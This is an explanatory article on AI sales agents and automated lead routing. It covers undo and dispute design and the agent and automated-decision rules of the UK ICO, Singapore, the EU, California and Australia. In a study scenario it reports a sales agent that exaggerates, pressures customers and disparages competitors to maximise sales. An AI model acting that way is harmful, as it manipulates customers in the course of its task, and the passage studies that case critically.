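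Salesforce's design is a useful starting point for a log that sellers can read. Several agents may work on the same deal, one updating a field while another drafts a follow-up or recommends a quote. Gong and colleagues had them store their actions in one shared structure, which the CRM and the messaging service Slack can display in the same way. Marta could in principle see everything the agents had done with her deals in one place, instead of searching each record. Gong and colleagues present the structure as a way to keep recommendations consistent and don't mention an undo function.

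Notices keep changes from going unseen, unless there are so many that nobody reads them. A daily summary could list the changes that moved Marta's forecast first and the corrected phone numbers last. A notice can also come too late, for example if the agent changes a deal's stage overnight and her manager opens the forecast at eight, but she doesn't read the notice until nine. The software could keep the old stage in the forecast and mark the new one as proposed until she has had a working day to object.

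A seller can easily undo a change to one field, but other people may already have used the wrong value. When Marta restores the stage of a deal, her manager may still have yesterday's forecast in a slide presentation. The agent may also make the same change again the next night, because the email that led to the error is still there. An undo should therefore prevent the agent from repeating the change until it has new evidence, and it should correct the reports that used the wrong value. The closest a seller can come to undoing a sent email is to apologize, and an apology may not be enough to fix a mistake in a contract.

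Marta needs a way to dispute a score or an assignment, since she can't reverse it herself. She can't dispute a decision she doesn't know about, so the software must first let her find out about it. If it hides 60 of her 100 leads, a search box would let her look up a former customer by name and ask for him back. In the earlier example, hiding five such customers cost her 250 a month, and she could recover most of that without reading through the other 55 hidden leads.

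A successful dispute may come too late to recover the lead, because Jonas has already called the customer. Suppose Marta shows that a faulty rule gave her 80 leads last month and Jonas 120. Her manager could give her 120 and Jonas 80 next month, but Jonas would then earn 500 less than with an even split because of a fault that wasn't his. The employer could instead pay Marta 500, the average commission on the 20 leads she missed. That seems fairer, since the employer chose the rule, and it would give the employer a reason to find such faults early.

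### What the ICO expects of agents

On 8 October 2026 the ICO opened a call for evidence on how organisations manage the data protection risks of agents. According to National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* (2026), it has 45 questions on six subjects: security, transparency, accountability, automated decisions, fairness and purpose limitation, and the lawful basis for using personal data. The call's definition of agents covers language-model systems with tools, memory and some autonomy in using them, which would include the sales agents from Salesforce and HubSpot.

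According to The Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO expects the level of autonomy in the meantime to be a "deliberate" design choice, with permissions and approval thresholds in proportion to the risk. The ICO suggests registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. Organisations should be able to tell when an agent is operating and to reconstruct what happened if it behaves unexpectedly.

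The most important expectation for sellers concerns automated decisions. An employer has to consider the whole workflow, because human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions isn't necessarily meaningful involvement. Suppose an agent scores Marta's leads, assigns them, writes to the customers and updates the deals, and her manager approves the email template once a month. The manager takes part in the workflow, but not in the decisions that determine Marta's share of the leads. According to The Legal 500's summary, the ICO asks much the same of the reviewer as it did in its draft guidance of March.

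The ICO also doubts that one general explanation at the start is enough when an agent's sources and recipients can change each time it runs. It accepts that more notices and approval steps will cause "friction" but suggests they may still be necessary. But there is evidence that people stop reading such requests after the first few dozen. A notice when the agent does something new, such as using a customer's social media posts for the first time, would inform people better than the same notice before every email.

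A user's instruction to an agent doesn't provide a lawful basis for everything the agent does with personal data. So Marta's request to "find out what you can about this customer" wouldn't by itself justify whatever the agent collected. TLT's *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026), another law firm's summary, mentions the risks that an agent uses more personal information than its task needs or discloses sensitive data to someone who shouldn't have it. Least privilege, which limits the agent's access to what its task requires, reduces both risks.

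Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said in a press release that "the fact AI agents act with autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO had taken the same view in January in *Data protection and privacy risks*, which rejects the idea of treating agents as legal entities that an organisation can blame for its errors. That text was part of a report on early-stage thinking, and the ICO asked readers not to treat it as guidance.

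The October expectations may change too. The call closed on 20 November, and guidance based on the answers should follow in spring 2027, according to *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, a blog post by ICO executive director Malcolm (2026).

### Singapore's framework

Singapore published the first version of its framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), calls it the world's first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. IMDA revised it in May after hearing from more than 60 companies. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

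IMDA wants a person's approval at significant checkpoints. These include high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything the user has chosen to check. It gives sending communications as an example of an irreversible action. Taken literally, that would make Marta approve every email her agent sends. But IMDA also says that continuous human oversight of everything an agent does becomes impractical at scale. Approving a plan and a first batch of ten emails would be a reasonable compromise for routine follow-ups, but not for quotes.

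For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests asking reviewers for a written justification before they approve or reject. This is better than asking for one only when a manager overrides the software, because it makes agreeing with the software take as much effort as disagreeing.

It also recommends checking the reviewers. Those who rarely override the software or who respond very quickly may be approving without thinking, and an employer can use data analysis to find people whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. These measures can mislead. If nine managers approve their lists unread and the tenth reads each proposal, the analysis may single out the tenth. A manager who knows that his employer counts overrides can also reject a few good proposals to look attentive. When the figures look unusual, the employer still needs to examine the reviewer's actual decisions.

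Most of the framework's examples are companies' accounts of their own systems. The examples give an employer ideas to copy but much less evidence of how well those ideas work.

### Who may turn up the pressure

Most of these limits protect the seller, her employer or the people whose data the agent uses. Customers also need protection from tactics that benefit everyone on the selling side. In 30-minute interviews for *From Values to Frameworks*, Roberts and Zarrin (2025) asked 11 people who develop, market or sell agents about such a case.

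In the case, a company tells its sales agent to make as many sales as possible each quarter, and soon all its sellers are earning their maximum bonuses. The agent exaggerates, presses people to decide quickly, follows up often and disparages competitors. None of this is illegal, but complaints soar and customers leave. Some of the company's more effective human sellers use similar tactics. A member of the vendor's team then proposes a dial that lets each company using the agent adjust how aggressive it is. The interviewer asked whether and where the vendor should set a limit, and whether an agent should meet a higher standard than a person.

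The study classifies people's reasoning and doesn't count how many wanted the dial. Some left responsibility with whoever uses the software. A software engineer said that "you can't put any type of responsibility on the tool". Others wanted safeguards inside the product, and an engineering manager asked for a way for the agent to detect that its strategy was "not good". A third group appealed to morality beyond the law. One product manager said, "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong." Most of these remarks could have come from any of the interview's three scenarios, but the study does link one answer to the dial. Another product manager, who usually deferred to customers' business interests, made an ethical argument here, but only because ethics coincided with the long-term interests of the company and its customers.

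The study included 11 people, and a single researcher classified their answers, so it can't show how common each view is. Roberts and Zarrin acknowledge that some answers could fit more than one category.

The case also leaves out the seller, whose name is on the emails. A setting controlled by the company lets a sales director increase the pressure on Marta's customers, and she has to face them afterwards. A vendor could fix a maximum that no company can exceed, let the employer choose a level below it, and let each seller reduce the pressure further for her own customers. Sellers shouldn't be able to increase it, because in this case they collected the bonuses.

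## What the law requires of employers and vendors

Marta gets a cap on discounts or a search box for hidden leads only if her employer decides to provide one. Her legal rights depend largely on where she works. Suppose she and Jonas sell for the same company, which could be in Vienna, London, Los Angeles or Sydney. Software divides their 200 monthly leads in proportion to past sales, giving Jonas 120 and Marta 80, and nobody reviews the split.

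### The EU's prohibition and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018, prohibits the split if it is a solely automated decision with a significant effect, unless an exception applies. The article binds the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. This is normally Marta's employer. A vendor that only runs the software on the employer's instructions is a processor, and must follow those instructions and help the employer answer requests from staff. A vendor that produces scores for its own purposes, as SCHUFA did, is also a controller.

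One exception covers decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person affected. Marta's contract presumably obliges her employer to give her something to sell, but the employer would struggle to show that software has to set the shares, because a manager could do it by hand once a month. Another exception covers decisions that EU or national law authorises, and the GDPR's recitals give monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as examples. The last exception is explicit consent. Regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer, and Marta could hardly refuse if it meant getting no leads. A self-employed seller with several clients could refuse more easily, so her consent would be more likely to be valid.

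An employer that relies on a contract or on consent must still let Marta get human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. It must also tell her that it makes such decisions, how they work and how they are likely to affect her. She can ask for this information again, and the employer normally has a month to answer.

If the company refuses, Marta can complain to the data protection authority or go to court. The authority can fine the company up to 20 million euros or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Compensation is harder to get, because she would have to show what a lawful procedure would have given her, and a manager might also have chosen 60 to 40.

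### What counts as an explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice considered the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's finances too weak. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to get from the personal data to that result. The company can't satisfy this duty by handing over a complicated formula or describing every step of the calculation, since few people could understand either. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how much the result would have changed if the data had been different.

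For Marta, such an explanation could be one sentence: "With one more sale last month, you would have received 91 leads instead of 80." She would have made 5 of the 11 sales, and 5/11 of 200 leads is about 91. She can check this against her own records. She can also see that the rule counts sales but ignores how many leads each seller had, which is the fault she would want to challenge.

She can also work out Jonas's sales from the sentence. If 4 sales earn her 40% of the leads, the two of them made 10 sales, so he made 6. A similar difficulty arose in Dun & Bradstreet over trade secrets. The court held that a company can't simply withhold information on such grounds. It must give the disputed information to the authority or court handling the case, which then weighs the competing interests. The judges also rejected an Austrian rule that generally put trade secrets ahead of the right of access.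 Sales teams often post their monthly figures on the wall, so an employer would have trouble arguing that Jonas's total is confidential.

Marta has this right only if the decision is solely automated. If a manager meaningfully reviews the split, she can still ask for a copy of her personal data, but she can't rely on the judgment to get the logic explained.

### Whether past sales are "individual behaviour"

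The EU's AI Act assigns duties according to what a system is for. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and its point 4 includes AI intended to "allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics" or to monitor and evaluate people's performance and behaviour at work. Point 4 covers work-related contractual relationships and mentions self-employment in its title, so it isn't limited to employees.

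Giving Marta a lead to call is giving her a task, even if her employer calls it an opportunity. It is less clear that her past sales count as behaviour. Her employer could argue that a sale is a result, which depends on the customer and on luck as well as on what she did. The wording gives this argument some support, because the drafters named "performance" alongside "behaviour" in the part on evaluation but left it out of the part on allocating tasks.

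But the employer routes leads by Marta's sales record because it thinks the record shows how good she is. It would have no reason to do so if the record reflected only luck. The allocation is therefore based on ability, which is a personal characteristic. Even if a court disagreed, the software has to evaluate each seller's performance before it can route leads, so it would fall under the other half of the same point. A system that also uses how fast Marta answers or how many calls she makes is an easier case, because those are plainly behaviour.

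A better defence for the employer is that the software may not be AI. The Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people, such as "divide the leads in proportion to past sales". A model that learns from old deals which seller suits which customer is an AI system. The Act therefore probably covers the learned model but not the fixed formula, although the formula can cost Marta just as much. The GDPR does not distinguish between learned models and fixed formulas.

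The Act also exempts some listed systems that don't materially influence a decision, such as those that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. An employer can't use this exemption if the system profiles people, and predicting a seller's performance from her record is profiling. Even a score that concerns only customers can come under point 4 if the employer also uses it to judge sellers.

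### Duties for high-risk systems, from December 2027

Vendors have most of the duties under the Act. Before selling a high-risk system, a vendor must manage the system's risks, test its accuracy, document how it works, build in logging and human oversight, and assess whether it complies.

An organisation that uses the system is a deployer under the Act. Marta's employer would have to follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, and keep the logs for at least six months. It would also have to tell sellers and their representatives before it starts using the system at work. Marta could ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly and adversely affected her. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated, so she might have a right to an explanation under the AI Act where she has none under the GDPR.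 Six months of logs may not be enough for her, because if one lucky month for Jonas set the split a year ago, the employer may already have deleted the entries that show it.

An employer can take on the vendor's duties by accident. Whether a system is high-risk under the Act depends on its intended purpose, as the vendor describes it in its instructions and advertising. If Marta's employer buys a general assistant and then has it rank sellers for dismissal, the employer has changed the purpose to a high-risk one and counts as the provider.

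These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment. Systems already in use by that date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, so an employer that installs a routing model in November 2027 may avoid the high-risk rules for years.

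### Sellers who work through a platform

The EU's Platform Work Directive is stricter but covers few sellers. It applies to digital labour platforms, meaning services that organise paid work by individuals at a customer's request, at least partly online, and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. Uber is the standard example. An ordinary employer that routes leads to its own staff isn't a platform, because its customers ask for its products, not its sellers' labour. A website where companies hire freelance sellers by the job could be one.

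On such a platform, the rules cover systems that "take or support" decisions about access to assignments and earnings. The platform must tell workers about these systems and what they take into account. Only a person may decide to suspend or close an account. Workers can ask the platform to review a decision, and it must reply with reasons within two weeks. Most of these rights also cover the self-employed. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and a seller's rights against a private platform will depend mainly on those laws.

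### Britain's change from prohibition to safeguards

Until 5 February 2026, Britain had nearly the same rule as the EU. Fieldfisher's *Article 22* reproduces the old text, which had exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and consent. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the old rule with Articles 22A to 22D. The ICO describes the new rules as "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026).

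An employer in London may now let software divide the leads without fitting into one of the old exceptions. It still needs a lawful basis for using personal data, but its own legitimate interest in running a sales team can be enough. If the decision is significant and solely automated, the employer must:

- give Marta information about the decision
- let her make representations about it
- let her obtain human intervention from the employer
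- let her contest it.

The stricter rule still applies to sensitive data such as health or trade union membership. If the software reduced Marta's leads because of data about her illness, the employer would need her explicit consent or a specific legal ground.

Under the ICO's draft guidance, as quoted by Slaughter and May, the information an employer gives must let a person "meaningfully understand the decision and the specific aspects of their case that influenced it". An employer can't meet this standard by repeating its general privacy notice. The standard is close to the one in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and the sentence about the 91 leads would probably satisfy both.

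The four articles don't set a deadline for human intervention or specify what the person intervening must do about a lead Jonas has already called. If that person looks at the split, understands it and keeps it, Marta has received what Article 22C entitles her to. An EU employer in the same position would have to justify using the software at all.

The date of the decision also matters because the new rules aren't retroactive, as Erskine-Fox (2026) points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. If software cut Marta's leads in January 2026, she can argue that the decision was unlawful under the old article, but for a cut made in March she can only demand the safeguards.

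The scope of these rules may change again. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, that a type of decision does or doesn't have a significant effect. Ministers could use this power to settle whether lead routing counts.

The ICO is also preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. According to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* (2026), the regulations that require it took effect on 12 May. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) advises any organisation that uses automated tools to "make or support decisions about people" to start assessing those tools now, including any it bought from someone else. This advice extends to companies without a British office if they monitor the behaviour of people in Britain, as an American employer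 may do when its software tracks a seller in London. A statutory code doesn't itself create new duties, but courts and the ICO must take it into account where it is relevant.

### California's notice, and the opt-out Marta doesn't get

California's rules cover Marta's situation more explicitly than any of the European texts do. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define a significant decision to include "allocation or assignment of work for employees" and pay, including bonuses and other incentive pay. The rules apply when technology makes such a decision without the required human involvement, and Marta doesn't have to prove that her loss is large enough to qualify.

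Employers that already use automated decisionmaking technology must comply with California's rules by 1 January 2027. The rules apply to businesses covered by the state's privacy act, in practice mainly medium-sized and large for-profit employers, according to Argento, Gordon and Ray in *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Create New Compliance Challenges*.

Before using the software on Marta's data, her employer must give her a notice that explains in plain language:

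- what decision the software makes
- which kinds of personal information affect its output
- how the employer uses that output to make the decision.

The regulations give examples of what the last point may include, such as the other factors in the decision and the role of a manager who takes part without properly reviewing the split. Because these are only examples, an employer whose manager clicks "approve all" may not have to disclose this. The employer can give one notice covering regular use instead of a new one for each lead.

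A person may generally opt out of automated decisions. An employer doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets the person appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. For allocating work and setting pay, it doesn't have to offer either option if it uses the technology solely for that purpose and the technology works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The notice then only has to name the exception.

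Marta will therefore usually have no opt-out, but she can argue that her employer doesn't meet the conditions. If the employer also uses the software to choose whom to demote, it isn't using it solely to allocate work. If the rule sends every lead to whoever has the most sales, the employer would have trouble showing that the software works for the purpose of finding the best seller, because Marta gets no leads.

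Marta keeps the right of access. On request, the employer must explain the purpose and logic of the software, its output about her and how it used that output. If it used the software on her more than four times in a year, it may instead summarise the outputs and the factors that mattered on average over the previous 12 months. For lead routing, a summary is more useful than separate explanations because Marta's complaint is about the split over a year, which no single lead would show. The employer may leave out trade secrets, and the California rule doesn't require it to show them to a regulator or court first, as the judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* does.

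A self-employed seller has a weaker claim to information about routing. The definition covers independent contractors' pay, but its wording on allocating work refers to work "for employees". She could argue that routing determines her pay because her commission depends on the leads she gets. A company could answer that the software assigned work and the customers determined the commission.

The employer must also assess the risks. The regulations list "compensating consumers at lower rates based upon profiling" among the harms it may consider, and "consumers" here includes employees. The employer has until 31 December 2027 to assess systems it was already using when the regulations took effect. The people who operate the system must take part in the assessment, but the employer doesn't have to consult the affected sellers. A vendor whose technology was trained on personal information must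 give the employer all the facts it has that the employer needs for the assessment. This could remove some of the employer's excuses for not knowing how a score works, but the vendor has to inform only the employer, and the employer doesn't have to send the report to Marta.

### California's law on discipline and dismissal

A second California law limits how Marta's employer could use software to discipline or dismiss her if her results fell too far. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), a page on a legislation-tracking site, reproduces the final text. Employers may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer can't use any output that this person finds inaccurate, incomplete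 or misleading.

The employee must receive a written notice when she learns of the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied mainly on such a system, that a person reviewed the result, and whom she can contact. She can then ask for a meaningful description of the data about her that the system used.

Suppose the software flags Marta as one of the company's weakest sellers, and her manager prepares to dismiss her. The law lets him corroborate the flag with the same data that produced it. Those data will correctly show that she made 4 sales and Jonas made 6. Nothing explicitly requires the manager to ask how many leads each of them had. If he finds out, he may conclude that the flag is misleading, in which case the employer can't use it.

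If no software flags Marta, the law may not help her, because its definition of an automated decision system excludes databases and other compilations of data. A manager who opens the CRM, sees that she has missed her quota and dismisses her has relied on a database. He may never consider that automated routing led to the missed quota.

In a legal action, once someone shows that the employer used an automated system to discipline a worker, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The law leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, and doesn't itself give the employee a right to sue. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which would be minor for a large employer, but a court can also order the employer to stop the violations and award punitive damages.

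The law also allows a union to waive these rights in a collective agreement if the agreement provides other protection from management by algorithm.

### Australia's entry in a privacy policy

From 10 December 2026, Australia's Privacy Act will require organisations to disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty covers decisions that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect a person's rights or interests. It applies if a computer program uses personal information about that person to make the decision or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it. The policy must state the kinds of decisions and personal information involved.

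The new duty covers programs that only help a person decide, so an employer can't avoid it by adding a human reviewer. Marta can read that the company uses sales records to allocate leads, but the duty doesn't entitle her to know why she received 80 leads, to appeal or to opt out.

As an employee, Marta may not get even that. Australia's Privacy Act largely exempts private employers when they handle an employee's records for purposes directly related to her employment, and a routing rule based on her sales seems to qualify. The exemption doesn't cover a self-employed seller's data, so in this respect she is better protected than Marta in Australia, though less protected in California. The Act also exempts most businesses with an annual turnover of 3 million Australian dollars or less.

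### The laws applied to Marta's three problems

The table covers the case where Marta is an employee of a large company and nobody meaningfully reviews what the software does. The duties listed are owed to her, except where the table mentions the customer.

| Law and starting date | Routing by past sales | Emails sent in her name | Edited deal stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, since 25 May 2018 | Unlawful without an exception, if the effect is significant; she can demand an explanation | No decision about her, but general rules on using her data apply | Not a decision by itself; she can have false data about her corrected |
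| EU AI Act, high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | Probably high-risk if a model learned it, probably not if it is a fixed formula | No duty to her; the customer may have to know that he is dealing with AI | High-risk only if the system is meant to evaluate sellers |
| Platform Work Directive, national laws due by 2 December 2026 | Covers sellers on labour platforms only | No specific duty | No specific duty for ordinary employers |
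| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D, since 5 February 2026 | Lawful with safeguards, if the effect is significant | As in the EU | As in the EU |
| California's privacy rules, from 1 January 2027 | Notice and access, usually no opt-out | Not a significant decision | Covered only if the output decides her pay or work |
| California's SB 947, from 1 July 2027 | Not covered | Covered only if an automated system's judgement of them leads to discipline | Covered only if they feed an automated system that leads to discipline |
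| Australia's Privacy Act, from 10 December 2026 | Probably exempt, because she is an employee | Not covered | Probably exempt or not covered |

The middle column has the fewest entries. None of these laws clearly requires an employer to ask Marta before an agent writes to customers in her name. The laws on marketing email protect the recipient. So does the AI Act's rule, which has applied since 2 August 2026, that people should know when they are interacting with AI. The GDPR comes closest, because her name and address are personal data. If her employer uses them on the basis of its legitimate interests, she can object, and the employer must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. The employer would probably reply that customers need a named contact. She would then have to argue that they can have one without believing that she wrote every word.

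A changed deal stage describes a customer's progress towards buying, so it may not count as a decision about the seller either. Any harm to Marta comes later, when her manager judges her by it. If the CRM records that Marta changed the stage when the agent did, that entry is inaccurate data about her, and the GDPR gives her the right to have it corrected. California law gives a similar right. Neither right helps her much if the record correctly names the agent but her manager doesn't check it.

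Hidden leads don't appear in the table because the answer depends on whose data the software uses. A score based only on customers' data can remove 60 leads from Marta's list without using any data about her. Australia's new duty clearly doesn't apply to that score, since it applies only when the software uses personal information about the person affected. The British and Californian texts don't specify whose data must be used. Article 22C covers a significant decision about someone that is based "entirely or partly on personal data", and California covers technology that "processes personal information". Marta could argue that a decision about her leads is covered even if it uses only customers' data. But both laws give her rights to information about her own data, so even if she won, the explanation might be short.

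### Employers' objections to the cost

Employers fought hardest over California's privacy rules. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, objected that a draft conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions. The state's privacy agency then narrowed the rules to exclude tools that merely facilitate a decision and shortened the list of significant decisions, according to Privacy World's *California Privacy Agency Rolls Out New Regulations and Approves $1.35 Million Penalty* (2025). Argento and colleagues, who advise employers, still call the final version "burdensome" and the most stringent in the United States.

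In its replies to public comments, the California Privacy Protection Agency said the definition isn't overly broad because it addresses a higher-risk use, one without human involvement. One comment had asked how the agency would judge human involvement at businesses with few staff. That worry is reasonable, because a sales team of five may have one manager, who knows everyone's customers but has no time to examine 500 assignments a month.

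The cost per seller is much higher at small companies. Suppose, using invented figures, that a risk assessment and legal advice cost 40,000, one seller in ten asks for an explanation each year, and each answer takes two hours at 50 an hour. A company with 200 sellers then spends 42,000, or 210 per seller, while a company with 20 sellers spends 40,200, or 2,010 per seller. Because a fixed cost is always higher per seller when there are fewer sellers, there is good reason for the exemptions for small companies in California and Australia. For the larger company, 210 is little compared with the 6,000 a year that Marta loses to an uneven split. However, an explanation doesn't give her the 6,000 back, so the comparison is fair only if explanations lead some employers to correct their rules.

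A stronger complaint is that the requirements overlap. An employer that sends the notices required by SB 947 doesn't have to send substantially similar ones under other state laws, but the privacy agency's rules still apply to the businesses they cover. A large employer may therefore have to give Marta one notice before it uses the software and another when it dismisses her. Privacy World adds that other states take a broader approach, so a company operating in several states must either follow the strictest rules everywhere or keep separate procedures.

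Newsom accepted a version of the employers' argument in 2025, when he vetoed an earlier bill that also covered hiring and promotion. HR Dive, a trade news site, reported that he objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". SB 947 is much narrower and limits its notice requirement to discipline and dismissal.

### Workers' objections to the gaps

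The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947, according to the California Legislature's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis written while the bill was in the Senate. The analysis describes limits on decisions about discipline, termination and deactivation. The main duties in the final law mention only discipline and termination. The word "deactivation" remains in the burden-of-proof clause, apparently as a leftover. A self-employed seller may therefore have no clear right under the law if a company closes her account.

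In Britain, the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, argued in its briefing to MPs, *The Data Use and Access Bill* (delli Santi, 2025), that the bill removed important protections and that Parliament should extend Article 22 to partly automated decisions. Parliament didn't do so. The European Trade Union Confederation has asked for a separate EU directive on algorithmic systems at work, which would cover ordinary employers as well as platforms.

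Extending the rules to partly automated decisions would help Marta. Employers in Vienna and London now have a reason to describe a manager's quick click as a review, and Marta cannot easily find out what the manager really does. If she could ask for an explanation whether or not a manager had reviewed the decision, the employer would gain less by exaggerating the manager's role.

However, such a rule would cover almost every use of sales software, so Newsom's objection would apply again. SB 947 shows one way to limit it. The law covers systems that merely assist a decision, but imposes its main duties only when the decision is to discipline or dismiss someone. A legislature could treat lead routing similarly, by requiring an explanation whenever software helps determine a substantial part of a seller's commission over several months, whether or not a person reviews the software's decisions.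 It would have to choose what percentage counts as substantial, and any choice would be somewhat arbitrary. It would also have to require employers to record how many leads each seller received. Without those records, neither Marta nor a court could tell whether she sold less because she was given fewer leads.
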